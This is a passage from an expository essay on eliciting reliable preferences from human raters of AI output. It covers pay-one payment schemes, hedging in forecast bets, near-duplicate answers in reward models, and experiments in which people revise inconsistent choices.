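| The sure $5 again, with a 25% chance of playing either option | 73% | 69% |
| A 25% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $7 | 56% | 75% |
| The picture with more black dots | 61% | 84% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, but the last two are too large for that. The near-identical figures in the first row also suggest that few people multiplied the probabilities together, since anyone who did would have seen the sure $5 as a 2% chance of $5.

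Everyone wanted to find the picture with more dots, because a correct answer paid $6 and a wrong one $1. Pay-one therefore can't have changed what people preferred, only how hard they looked. Under pay-one, the question had only a 1 in 48 chance of determining their pay, so the extra $5 for a correct answer was worth about ten cents on average. The median person spent 20 seconds on the question under pay-one and 57 seconds when it alone determined their pay.

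On the two questions that pay-one distorted, the people whose last answer paid nothing were close to 50/50, with 45% taking the safer gamble and 49% finding the right picture. On the other two questions, they answered much like the people who were earning money. So pay-one seems to distort answers mainly where money changes how much effort people make. The card experiment fits this pattern, since neither the money nor the scheme made a difference there. But the pattern rests on only four questions, and nobody in these studies rated AI output. If it holds for AI output too, that would be a problem for developers who pay raters more to get them to make an effort.

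### Why single questions can agree and pairs disagree

Earlier tests of pay-one compared answers one question at a time, which can miss a serious distortion. Suppose half of people choose the safe option in each of two questions, whether each question is asked alone or both are asked under pay-one. When each question is asked alone, the same people might play safe both times. Under pay-one, everyone might spread their risks by playing safe in one question and gambling in the other. The share of people who gave matching answers would then fall from 100% to zero, but a researcher comparing one question at a time would see no change and conclude that pay-one was harmless.

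Calford and Chakraborty could check pairs of questions because the same people answered under both kinds of payment. Pay-one distorted five of the six pairs. In one of them, the first question offers a sure $5 as an option and the second offers a 25% chance of $5. The second question divides every chance of winning in the first by four, so a person who maximises expected utility should make the matching choice in both. Under pay-one, 59% of people did.

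Pay-one had not noticeably changed answers about the sure $5, even among people who answered the other question the same way. Calford and Chakraborty could therefore combine those answers with answers to the other question from people whose pay depended only on that question. By this estimate, 69% of people chose alike, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%. The ordinary pay-one data understated how consistent people were.

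Developers use a rater's answers jointly when they compare her answers about related items to check her consistency. If they pay for one item chosen at random and she puts little effort into each, some of her inconsistency may come from the payment scheme. Removing her from the data would then blame her for an effect of how she was paid.

### Hedging

A person hedges when she bets against the outcome she favours, so that winning the bet softens the disappointment. Suppose raters vote on which of two finished reports they will all receive. To one rater, report A is worth $25 and report B is worth nothing. She has a $10 fee and thinks A has a 60% chance of winning. The developer asks her for q, her forecast of the probability that A will win, and pays her $10 times the forecast's quadratic score. If she cared only about her expected total, she would report 60%.

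Now suppose she is risk-averse, so that each doubling of her total pleases her equally (a logarithmic utility function). Let p be her true belief. Her best forecast satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (her total if A loses / her total if A wins)

which gives q = 40%. She thinks A will probably win but forecasts that it will probably lose. An honest forecast would leave her with $43.40 if A won and $16.40 if it lost. The hedged one leaves her with $41.40 or $18.40. She gives up 40 cents on average to narrow the gap by $4.

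This can't happen in the betting model, where every dollar is worth the same, so the totals don't matter. That assumption is often roughly true for small bets. If the same rater thinks of her total as including $1,000 in savings, she reports 59%, which is close enough to 60% for most purposes. In the *ExpEcon Methods* lecture notes, Healy (2026) traces the advice to keep payments small to Leonard Savage, who worked out the general theory of scoring rules in 1971.

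The betting model instead needs large stakes, because its guarantee depends on raising them until everyone finds it worthwhile to learn. Large bets can distort a rater's reports even when she doesn't care which answer wins. Someone with $1,000 and the same logarithmic utility who is 90% sure of an outcome would report 90% if $10 depended on her forecast. If $6,750 depended on it, she would report about 80%, because a wrong forecast would hurt her more than a right one would please her.

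The effect of a distorted forecast depends on how the researcher uses it. Camara and colleagues base their estimate on the stated values alone, so a hedged forecast does no direct harm. Hedging also needn't weaken the incentive to learn. In the example with the two reports, the hedging rater would pay $2.38 to learn the winner in advance, compared with $2.40 for someone who cares only about the expected total. The "surprisingly popular" method is more vulnerable because it chooses an answer by comparing the votes with the forecasts. If many supporters of A understated their forecasts, A would look more surprisingly popular than it was.

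Laboratory evidence suggests that people hedge when the opportunity is obvious. *Belief elicitation in experiments*, by Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, compared a design that allows hedging with one that in theory leaves nothing to hedge. It found no major problem unless the opportunities to hedge were very prominent. When they were transparent and the incentive was strong, many people noticed and responded, and some changed their behaviour because they expected others to hedge. Healy cites a 2013 study by Armantier and Treich that found very little hedging. A bet on the result of one's own vote is about as transparent as a hedging opportunity can be, so the milder findings offer a developer little reassurance.

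### Paying for one stage, or paying in lottery tickets

One remedy is to toss a coin and either give the rater the winning report or pay her for the forecast, but not both. If the coin selects the forecast, she no longer has $25 from report A to protect. This applies pay-one to the two stages, and it relies on monotonicity.

A second remedy is to pay for forecasts in lottery tickets. Instead of a score of 0.84 earning $8.40, it earns an 84% chance of a fixed $10 prize. If the bet is all she has at stake, she ends up either with the prize or without it, and all she can do is make the prize as likely as possible. Her attitude to risk then drops out, however large the prize. But she still has a reason to hedge if she receives report A as well, because a $10 prize is worth more to her when she has lost $25. In the example, tickets on their own make the hedging worse:

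| What the rater gets | Forecast from a rater who believes 60% |
|---|---|
| Winning report and a money bet | 40% |
| Winning report and a ticket bet | 35% |
| Winning report or a money bet, by coin toss | 58% |
| Winning report or a ticket bet, by coin toss | 60% |

The coin toss works only if the developer can withhold the result of a choice. He can decide not to send someone a report, for example. But if the vote decides which model a company releases, the rater will live with the result whichever stage the coin selects, so she still has a reason to hedge.

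Tickets also require an assumption that Healy calls subjective-objective reduction. If a rater believes A has a 40% chance of winning, and their forecast earns an 84% chance of the prize if A wins and a 64% chance if A loses, they have to treat this as a 72% chance of the prize. Experiments address the separate question of whether people handle such payments well.

Healy prefers a list of 100 simple choices. In row 1, the rater chooses between $8 if A wins and a 1% chance of $8. The stated chance rises by one percentage point per row, up to 100%. The researcher draws one row at random and carries out the rater's choice in that row. If the rater thinks A has a 60% chance of winning, she should take the bet on A in rows 1 to 59 and the stated chance in rows 61 to 100. The list is another form of pay-one, so it needs only monotonicity, and she doesn't have to combine the odds. But it gives her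 half the incentive of a ticket bet with the same prize, so the researcher has to double the prize.

The list works less well for the forecasts in the betting model because they concern an average or a vote share instead of a single event. A rater would have to treat an uncertain percentage as equivalent to its average, which brings back a version of the assumption. Healy's notes suggest asking instead how likely it is that one randomly drawn person made a given choice. For vote shares, the quadratic score then gives her just as much reason to learn as a bet on the share itself would. If support for A is s, betting on one random voter adds s(1 − s) to her expected penalty, and nothing she learns or reports can change that amount.

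None of this avoids the dilution seen in the dot-counting task. In the earlier example, where support for A is either 70% or 30%, a rater needed stakes of about $156 to make a $1 evaluation worthwhile. If she judges 100 pairs and only one counts, the stakes have to rise to $15,600. The developer's expected cost stays the same, but a risk-averse rater has less incentive to evaluate each pair. With $1,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, she finds a $15,600 prize only about 19 times as attractive as a $156 one. Since each pair has a one-in-a-hundred chance of counting, she has about a fifth of the intended incentive to read it.

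That makes pay-one a poor fit for long rating sessions and a better fit for a few important questions. For experiments in general, Azrieli and colleagues recommend pay-one, keeping the decisions as separate as possible and using a physical device such as a die to select the one that counts.

### When time runs out

Camara and colleagues' proof for betting also relies on the assumption that one inquiry never rules out another. A time limit breaks this assumption, because a rater may have to choose between reading up on her colleagues and evaluating the answer herself.

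In the 70-or-30 example, suppose a rater has ten minutes either to evaluate the two answers or to read a summary of what earlier raters thought, which correctly identifies the more popular answer 90% of the time. Suppose everyone else evaluates. Under the quadratic score, evaluating improves her expected bonus by 0.0064λ, as before. Reading the summary improves it by 0.0256λ, four times as much, because it cuts the variance of her forecast from 0.04 to 0.0144.

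If she had time for both, she would read the summary first, and evaluating would then add 0.0009λ. The developer could still get her to make a $1 evaluation by raising λ above about $1,080. If she has only ten minutes, no λ is high enough, because raising λ increases the value of reading the summary by the same factor. It is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to evaluate.

If all the raters read the same summary instead, they will all lean the same way, and one time in ten it will be the wrong way. Hiring more raters won't help. The review in the GPT-5 upgrade example caused no such error, but only because it was never wrong. A developer could hide earlier ratings until everyone has voted, although raters might then spend their ten minutes thinking about their colleagues' habits. It would be safer to allow enough time for both.

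### Replies that are worth having only together

The value of one choice can depend on another, regardless of how raters are paid. Suppose a user can ask for the same dangerous instructions in two ways. If the model refuses both requests, it prevents some harm. If it refuses only one, it annoys honest users and protects nobody, since anyone who wants the instructions can ask the other way. We can assign a value of 0 to answering both, 1 to refusing both and −1 to refusing only one.

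No pair of separate scores can represent these preferences. Let a be the score for refusing the first request instead of answering it, and b the score for refusing the second. Refusing either request alone is worse than answering both, so a and b must both be negative. But refusing both is better than answering both, so a + b must be positive, which is impossible if a and b are both negative.

A rater who judges one reply at a time has to guess how the model will handle the other version of the request. She should prefer the reply, whether an answer or a refusal, that matches her guess. Two raters with identical values could therefore choose opposite replies because they guessed differently, even if both fully evaluated the reply in front of them. One PluriHarms rater gave two similar reactor requests harm scores of 100 and 0. A model trained to match that rater would refuse one request and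 answer the other.

Scoring each choice separately assumes what economists call separability, meaning that a rater's preference over one choice doesn't depend on the others. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) makes a similar assumption to define people's preferences over one part of an outcome. In its experiment on choosing for others, it assumes that someone who ranks one option above another at one scale of payment ranks them the same way at every scale. The equivalent for a chatbot is that a rater who prefers a refusal to an answer prefers it however the model responds to everyone else. That is plausible for a poem or a recipe, but not for a safety rule.

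A developer could instead show raters whole sets of replies and ask which set they prefer. This shows raters the complementarity directly, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of requests. Ten requests with two possible replies each produce 1,024 sets. Raters would need to make fewer comparisons if they chose among a few consistent policies, such as refusing all requests of a certain kind or answering them all. The developer could then train the model to follow the policy they chose.

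### Answers that are almost the same

Near-copies raise the opposite problem, because each makes the other less useful to have as an option. Reward models usually assume that this doesn't matter. When a rater chooses from a list of any length, the Bradley-Terry formula extends to

P(y chosen from the list) = e^r(y) / (the sum of e^r over every answer in the list)

This implies that the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers stays the same whatever else is on the list, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

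*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) shows how the property fails for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the votes and they earn equal rewards. If "feline" is added with the same reward as "cat", the formula predicts a third of the votes for each word. In fact, "dog" would still get half the votes, and cat lovers would split the other half between "cat" and "feline".

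The error matters when a developer fits rewards to choices from longer lists. Xu and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. When each list had one answer from each model, a large majority preferred GPT-4's, and the fitted reward model correctly ranked GPT-4's answers higher. They then used lists with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. A large majority could still prefer GPT-4's style, but the reward model now ranked GPT-3.5's answers higher.

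Suppose raters see the three GPT-4 answers as interchangeable, and 70% of raters prefer their style to that of the lone GPT-3.5 answer. Each GPT-4 answer gets about 23% of the votes and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%, so the fitted reward for GPT-3.5 is about 0.25 higher. If raters compared only one GPT-4 answer with the GPT-3.5 answer, the fitted reward for GPT-4 would be about 0.85 higher. With all three near-copies on the list, GPT-4 ranks above GPT-3.5 only if more than 75% of raters prefer its style.

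Xu and colleagues say the flaw isn't pronounced in standard RLHF, where raters compare only two answers at a time, but it limits what else developers can try. Two other training methods of the time, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, could fail badly even with ordinary comparison data.

The reversal comes from a mistake in the formula that turns votes into rewards, so paying raters more wouldn't have prevented it. Everyone in the example votes for an answer she prefers, and a rater who bet on the vote shares could predict the split correctly. Developers who want to use longer lists can merge near-copies before counting the votes, or use a formula that lets similar answers share their support.

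## Experiments that let people revise their choices

Researchers can use carefully designed payments to get an honest record of people's choices, but they can't tell from that record whether people would stand by those choices. The most direct check is to show people an earlier choice, give them some reason to doubt it and let them change it. Economists have mostly done this with gambles, for which there are simple theoretical rules that people often break. People judged the behaviour of an AI system in only one of the studies below.

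### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people decide for themselves which of their choices were wrong. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to obey. Decision theorists call such rules axioms. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that someone who picks gamble P from P, Q and R should also pick P when only P and Q are on offer. (It shares its name with the property that fails when reward models meet near-copies, but here it concerns one person's choices.)

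Nielsen and Rehbeck made people's answers count by offering to use the rule to choose for them. Suppose a person accepted the rule above and the final draw selected that decision for payment. She picked a gamble, say P, from a new set of three, and the rule was then used to choose P over Q for her. If she had declined the rule, she chose between P and Q herself. When deciding whether to accept, she saw only a diagram of the rule in coloured circles with a written description, and knew that the gambles could pay anything from $0 to $30. Accepting therefore made sense only if she wanted the rule to apply in almost every case, or if she found choosing too much trouble.

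Some people might accept any rule an experimenter showed them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A. People accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

They then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because earlier subjects tended to break the rules on them. Wanting to follow a rule didn't make people break it less often. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

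In the last part, each person saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and the gambles she had chosen. The screen matched her gambles to the coloured circles and showed that the rule required different choices. She could drop the rule, change her gambles, do both or leave everything alone. Her original decisions stayed in the draw for payment alongside the revised ones, so she lost nothing by revising except some effort.

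| Rule | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed gambles to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

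In the few remaining cases, people changed both or chose new gambles that still broke the rule. Consistency means choosing the same way each time. Dominance means taking the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount. Under the two independence rules, a part that two gambles share shouldn't affect the choice between them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices of gamble and the 13% as mistaken choices of rule. The 47% depends heavily on the mix of questions, because 194 of the 468 conflicts involved dominance. Giving each rule equal weight would raise it to 57%. The researchers chose questions that would produce conflicts, so neither figure is an estimate of how often people make mistakes in ordinary life.

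The conflicts that people left alone are hard to interpret, because someone may hold on to both the rule and the exception, or may not see why they clash. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of people, yet they left almost half of its conflicts alone. Tiredness probably played a part. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in another version, where declining a rule cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

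### How many violations are mistakes

Some people might change their gambles to fit whatever rule is on the screen. To show that people favor a rule itself, a researcher has to compare it with its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, made this comparison for each rule using the original data and found a reliable difference only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Their preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 new people, confirmed the original findings with smaller effects.

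The lack of a difference for consistency means little, because there were only seven conflicts with its opposite. The evidence on independence is stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested it on 500 people online, who changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite just as often. Independence is probably the hardest of the six rules to grasp, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out.

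Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too good, because it showed each sensible rule beside an absurd opposite and gave no hint of why anyone might break the rule. They dropped the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They also let people revise all their choices under a rule together, including those that already obeyed it.

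Their main displays showed what both gambles would pay on the same draw. In one pair, the first gamble gives a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second gives the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so the first dominates. However, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30 on a fifth of the draws. Someone who would hate to see that happen may have a reason to choose the second.

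With these changes, 237 people in Bonn accepted the four tested rules 61% of the time on average, ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

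The definitions treat inaction unevenly. A person who breaks a rule and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator if she had declined the rule, but her case counts as unclear if she had accepted it. No one who changes nothing can count as having made a mistake, even if she was just too bored to revise her choices. Declining a rule is also weak evidence of rejecting it, since a person may expect to follow it without help or may like making her own choices.

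Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who declined a rule at the start, and some of them must have done so intentionally. When Herweg and colleagues also left these people out, the intentional share fell by about 30 points for each rule, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whom they count.

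### Showing the same choice in two forms

A researcher can also reveal a conflict without stating any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about how much they would have to spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same options in seven forms. One form might show a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 50% chance of a second draw, with equal chances of $108,000 and $52,000. Another would show the same option as a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of each smaller amount. The form shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the amounts and their chances.

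When a student's choices differed between two forms, the program showed her both, and she said whether it made sense for them to differ. If she said they should be the same, she could settle on either choice, swap both or change her mind and keep both. The program also included questions about pairs of choices that already matched. It went through all the conflicts twice and had a separate step for circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

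Benjamin and colleagues invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. These students revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs to match, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4% by the end of the second session, and their circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at a later step depending on whether they had first turned down a safe amount, and the rate of such differences was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think the amount turned down may really matter to some people. The lack of decline is also mild evidence that students weren't agreeing to every correction offered.

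The low rate of changes to matching pairs doesn't rule out that students revised their choices to appear consistent, because a student with that motive would also revise the pairs that clashed and leave the others alone. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have encouraged this, since the screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere. Students said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in only 1% of their explanations for revising, though few people would admit to that. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that future studies offer people the chance to change a revised choice back, which would be a better check.

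The second session provided a more useful test, because students who revised their choices only to make them consistent could have reached a different consistent set in each session. Their final choices agreed across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. The increase is too large to be chance, but it is small for such a long procedure.

The students' explanations also bear on whether they already had preferences for the procedure to find. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the rule behind the revision, because thinking may have helped the students understand their preferences. But we would also expect the second answer if the procedure had helped create the preference.

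### Asking again without giving a reason

People may correct themselves even if nobody points out a conflict. *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (Breig and Feldman, 2019) describes an experiment to test whether the randomness in people's choices reflects mistakes that could leave them worse off. Breig and Feldman ran the experiment in August and September 2019 and published the results in 2024. Participants divided budgets between risky payoffs in 25 problems, went through all 25 again and could then revise some of their answers.

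When participants revised an answer, the new answer replaced the old one for payment. They therefore couldn't spread their risk by giving different answers to the same problem, as people may deliberately do when both answers count.

Benjamin and colleagues, summarising a 2021 draft of the work, report that the revisions brought choices closer to expected utility theory. The average rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 means full consistency with the theory. That is about a quarter of the possible improvement, and it probably understates the effect because people could revise only some of their answers.

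This design puts little pressure on people to follow a rule, but, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it also gives little reason to prefer their second choices to their first. Greater consistency in the second choices is some evidence in their favor, since random changes would be unlikely to produce it. But people can also become consistent by adopting a habit, such as always picking the longer answer.

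*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found substantial evidence that people learn as they repeat risky choices, and agrees with Breig and Feldman that later choices should get more weight when inferring true preferences. It cautions that too many repetitions will tire people and make their answers worse. At the end of its experiment, the choices of a sizeable minority of participants still didn't fit any stable ranking, even allowing for indifference between some options.

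How a researcher presents the second look affects how much people revise. *(De)Noise* (2024) had people make decisions about 30 apartments and then review those decisions in one of five ways. All five led to some updating, but three led to more than the basic review did. If presentation alone can change the number of revisions, that number is a poor measure of how many mistakes people made.

### Betting on one's own later choice

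In these experiments, people could change their minds for free, but Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, made it costly. Each person receives some money at the start, then looks at a series of menus and marks one or more options on each. At the end, the experimenter draws one of the menus. If the person marked everything on it, she receives one of the options at random. Otherwise, she chooses again from that menu and receives whatever she picks. If she had marked that option, she keeps all her money. If not, she loses part of it.

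She is therefore betting that she will later choose one of the options she marked. Leaving the decision to chance does her no harm if she is indifferent, but otherwise she may get something worse.

Gerasimou tested this on 138 people at St Andrews, using six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. He combined the pairs into 50 menus of two, three or four options. On menus of two, people marked both options 16% of the time. Of the 138 people, 100 made at least 70% of their choices as if they had a stable ranking, with ties allowed. For 83% of those 100, the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie, and the average was more than three ties. A standard rating task that forces a choice would record each of those ties as a preference.

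But the design separates indifference from indecision only on menus of two. Suppose a person thinks card A has a 60% chance of turning out better than card B, and she will know by the end which is better. She expects the better card to be worth £5 more to her. If she marks only A and the penalty for switching is £2, there is a 40% chance that she will switch to B and pay it, so her expected loss is 80p. If she marks both, she has a 50% chance of getting the worse card, so her expected loss is £2.50. She should therefore mark only A, even though she is undecided.

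On a menu of three, she can mark two options, keep her full payment and still choose freely between them later. Marking an extra option is free insurance, so an undecided person should mark the two she is most likely to want. This may have inflated the number of ties that Gerasimou found. Among three options, a consistent person can have no tied pairs, one or three. People marked both options on 16.2% of two-option menus and all three on 6.6% of three-option menus. If those marks measure indifference, the share of three-option menus with exactly one tied pair is

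3 × 16.2% − 3 × 6.6% ≈ 29%

People marked exactly two options on 47% of them. Some of the extra marks could still be real ties, since an indifferent person loses nothing by marking only one option and may dislike leaving things to chance. But many probably came from people keeping their options open.

The penalty can also discourage people from switching after they change their minds. If it were £10 instead of £2, the person who marked A and later found that B was worth £5 more would keep A. The experimenter would then record a stable preference for A, even though the person now preferred B.

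Raising the penalty doesn't give her much more reason to think early, either. Let p be the probability that her first choice is right, d the amount she loses by having the wrong option and L the penalty. Finding out before she bets saves her, on average,

(1 − p) × (the smaller of d and L)

In the example, that is 80p with a £2 penalty and £2 with any penalty of £5 or more. Thinking would be worth the same £2 to her if there were no bet and her first choice were final. In Camara and colleagues' model, by contrast, larger bets on other people's answers can make learning worth almost any effort, because a rater can't make those answers match her forecast.

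For a paid rater who never receives the answer she picks, d is close to zero, so no penalty gives her much reason to think. The bet would be useful only if she had another reason to get the second choice right and learned something new between the two choices. Gerasimou gave people no further information about the cards, so his experiment tested whether their preferences were stable, not whether they were considered.

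Undecided raters may also need a way to say so. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) cites an experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti in which many people seemed to have no settled ranking of some options. Their choices were less consistent when they had to choose than when they could decline. Some inconsistency in ratings may therefore come from forcing raters to choose, which is a reason to offer them an "unsure" button. A bet that penalizes raters for changing their minds would hide this inconsistency but leave them undecided.

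### Whether the second choice is better

Someone can change her mind for good reasons without having made a mistake. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models a person who already knows the consequences of each option but gives some of them more weight when a prompt draws attention to them. For example, someone who chose a newer car over a larger donation to charity might switch to the donation after a reminder about moral consequences. In this model, her first choice was not an error.

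The theory predicts that if the prompt only adds emphasis, everyone who switches will move towards the option that is better on the emphasised point. Suppose a developer asks raters to reconsider the pasta answers with accuracy in mind, and some switch from A to B. They may have only just noticed the error, or they may have already seen it and now give it more weight. If another group switches from B to A after a reminder to think about usefulness, the revisions probably depend more on the prompt than on any mistake in the first choice. None of the experiments on gambles compared opposing prompts.

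A second choice that matches the first could also mislead because, as psychologists have long reported, people like an option more after choosing it, even if they chose it more or less arbitrarily. Many of Wu's raters defended answers they had rejected, which shows how easily people can justify a choice they believe they made. If choosing also changed what people liked, a rater's careless first click could become her sincere opinion, and asking her again would only confirm it.

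Much of the older evidence that choosing something makes people like it more doesn't rule out that they already preferred it. Suppose a person rates two posters equally, picks one and later rates it higher. She may have liked it slightly more from the beginning. In *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2023), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic avoided this problem by effectively randomising people's first choices, without deceiving them. They used gambles with real payoffs in a large preregistered online experiment, and found no support for the effect.

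That makes it less likely that an arbitrary first choice influences the second, at least for gambles with clearly stated payoffs. Preferences between two poems or two styles of advice may be easier to shift. The result also doesn't rule out that a rater repeats her first answer only to avoid looking careless.

### Reflection before judging an AI system

The closest application to AI has people reflect before their judgments become training data. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law (2025) had a language model guide each person through a conversation in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they cared about. A second language model then used the conversation to judge new behaviour on that person's behalf, which gave each person a separate reward model.

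Across studies with 30 participants in total, these models were 9% to 12% more accurate than similar ones built without the reflective conversation. They also needed fewer examples than standard supervised learning. This suggests that reflection gives developers useful information that a label alone doesn't provide, such as why someone objected to a behaviour. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few participants.

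The study involved no bets, and it tested how well a model could predict people's judgments, not whether those judgments were mistaken. A conversation would make someone easier to predict whether it shaped her values or uncovered them. The researchers describe people as constructing their preferences during the dialogue. To distinguish shaping from uncovering, a study would need something like Benjamin and colleagues' second session, with a fresh conversation some weeks later to see whether people express the same preferences.

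Even then, people can correct only the errors that reflection reveals. A guided conversation might help the pasta rater if it led her to explain how she thinks boiling works and then check whether she is right. But if she were asked only what she valued in an answer, she could truthfully say accuracy and choose A again.

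## Experiments that look for mistakes without asking for a revision

Other experiments look for mistakes without relying on people to notice their own. They check whether people understood the options, how sure they felt, or whether they behave the same way in tasks with a known right answer. Most use small gambles, and none uses ratings of AI output.

### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew what the chooser wanted and chose perfectly would have picked something else. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible when thinking takes effort. A considered preference also depends on what a person could still learn, so a rater's choice can be a mistake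 without being improvable in this narrower sense.

The tests were meant to show whether two well-known habits are tastes or errors. One is small-stakes risk aversion, where people often take a sure amount over a gamble that pays slightly more on average. The other is the common ratio effect. Some people who prefer a sure $14 to a 50% chance of $30 switch to the $30 gamble when the choice is between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. As with Calford and Chakraborty's paired questions, someone who maximises expected utility wouldn't switch.

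In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices, drawn from a set of 40. Half of the 40 were real gambles. A typical one offered a choice between $14 for sure and one ticket from a bag in which half the tickets paid $30 and the rest paid nothing. The sure amount was a dollar below the gamble's average payout in half of these choices and a dollar above it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount 50% of the time.

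The other half of the set were riskless copies, in which the bag still held tickets of different colours but every ticket paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30. Nobody has a good reason to prefer $14 to $15, so choosing the smaller amount is clearly an error.

In the description test, people filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid, and the researchers discounted any choice whose table was wrong. In the confidence test, people rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. In the pattern test, the analyst checks whether a habit seen in the gambles also appears in the riskless copies and, if it does, concludes that the same error causes both.

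A choice that passes a test may still contain an error that the test can't detect. Bernheim and colleagues worry more about false alarms, where a test flags a sound choice as a mistake. An analyst can combine several tests that each miss some errors, but a false alarm leads the analyst to discard a real preference.

### How far the tests disagree

| Test | How often people chose the safe option | Common ratio effect | What the test implies |
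|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 67% with a wrong table, 75% with a correct one | 8 points with a wrong table, 15 with a correct one | Caution is a real preference |
| Confidence | 43% when confidence was below 50, 78% otherwise | −15 points below 50, 19 otherwise | Lack of caution is suspect |
| Pattern | 64% in riskless copies, 76% in gambles | 14 points in riskless copies, 17 in gambles | Caution is an error |

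The common ratio effect is measured as the drop in safe choices when all the chances shrink. The figures for the description test come from people who filled in each table just before choosing. The other figures come from people who filled in the tables at the end, so the tables couldn't influence their choices.

A policymaker who relied on the pattern test would ignore people's reluctance to gamble, while one who relied on the confidence test would respect that reluctance and ignore the people who lacked it. The tests can't all be right about the same choices, so Bernheim and colleagues examined how each one goes wrong.

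The description test was the most dependable, but it missed many errors. In the riskless copies, people with a correct table chose the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% for people with a wrong one. About a quarter of the errors came from people with correct tables, who had written down two fixed amounts and then picked the smaller. They tended to pick the option that needed no arithmetic, which suggests that many distrusted their own calculations. The test probably misses more errors in real gambles, which leave more room for error than riskless copies.

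### What low confidence means

To find out why people lacked confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons. Four suggest that the choice could have been better: not understanding the options, misapplying one's own criterion, not having thought through one's aims, and relying on a doubtful shortcut. The other four, which don't suggest this, are seeing more than one right way to think about what one wants, being unsure how one will feel afterwards, knowing that the gamble may turn out badly, and finding the options nearly equal.

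For gambles, one of the four worrying reasons got the top rating in 22% of cases, and one of the harmless reasons did in 87% (ties count toward both). In half of the cases, the top reason was that the chosen option's outcome was uncertain. For the riskless copies, a worrying reason got the top rating in 52% of cases. So the same question about confidence seems to measure different things in different tasks.

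Enke and Graeber dispute this reading in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026). Bernheim and colleagues had questioned their research on confidence. They point out that the menu left out the most natural reason, that the person finds it hard to work out which option she prefers. People who blamed the uncertain outcome may have meant that the uncertainty made the decision hard.

They repeated the survey with 206 people and got almost the same ratings. They then asked the people who had blamed the uncertain outcome what they meant. Where this was the top reason, 74% said that not knowing what they would get made them unsure which option they preferred, and the rest said only that they didn't know how much they would get. In a separate dataset of 948 gambles, people contradicted themselves more often when a gamble's possible payouts were further apart, which also suggests that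 risk makes choosing harder.

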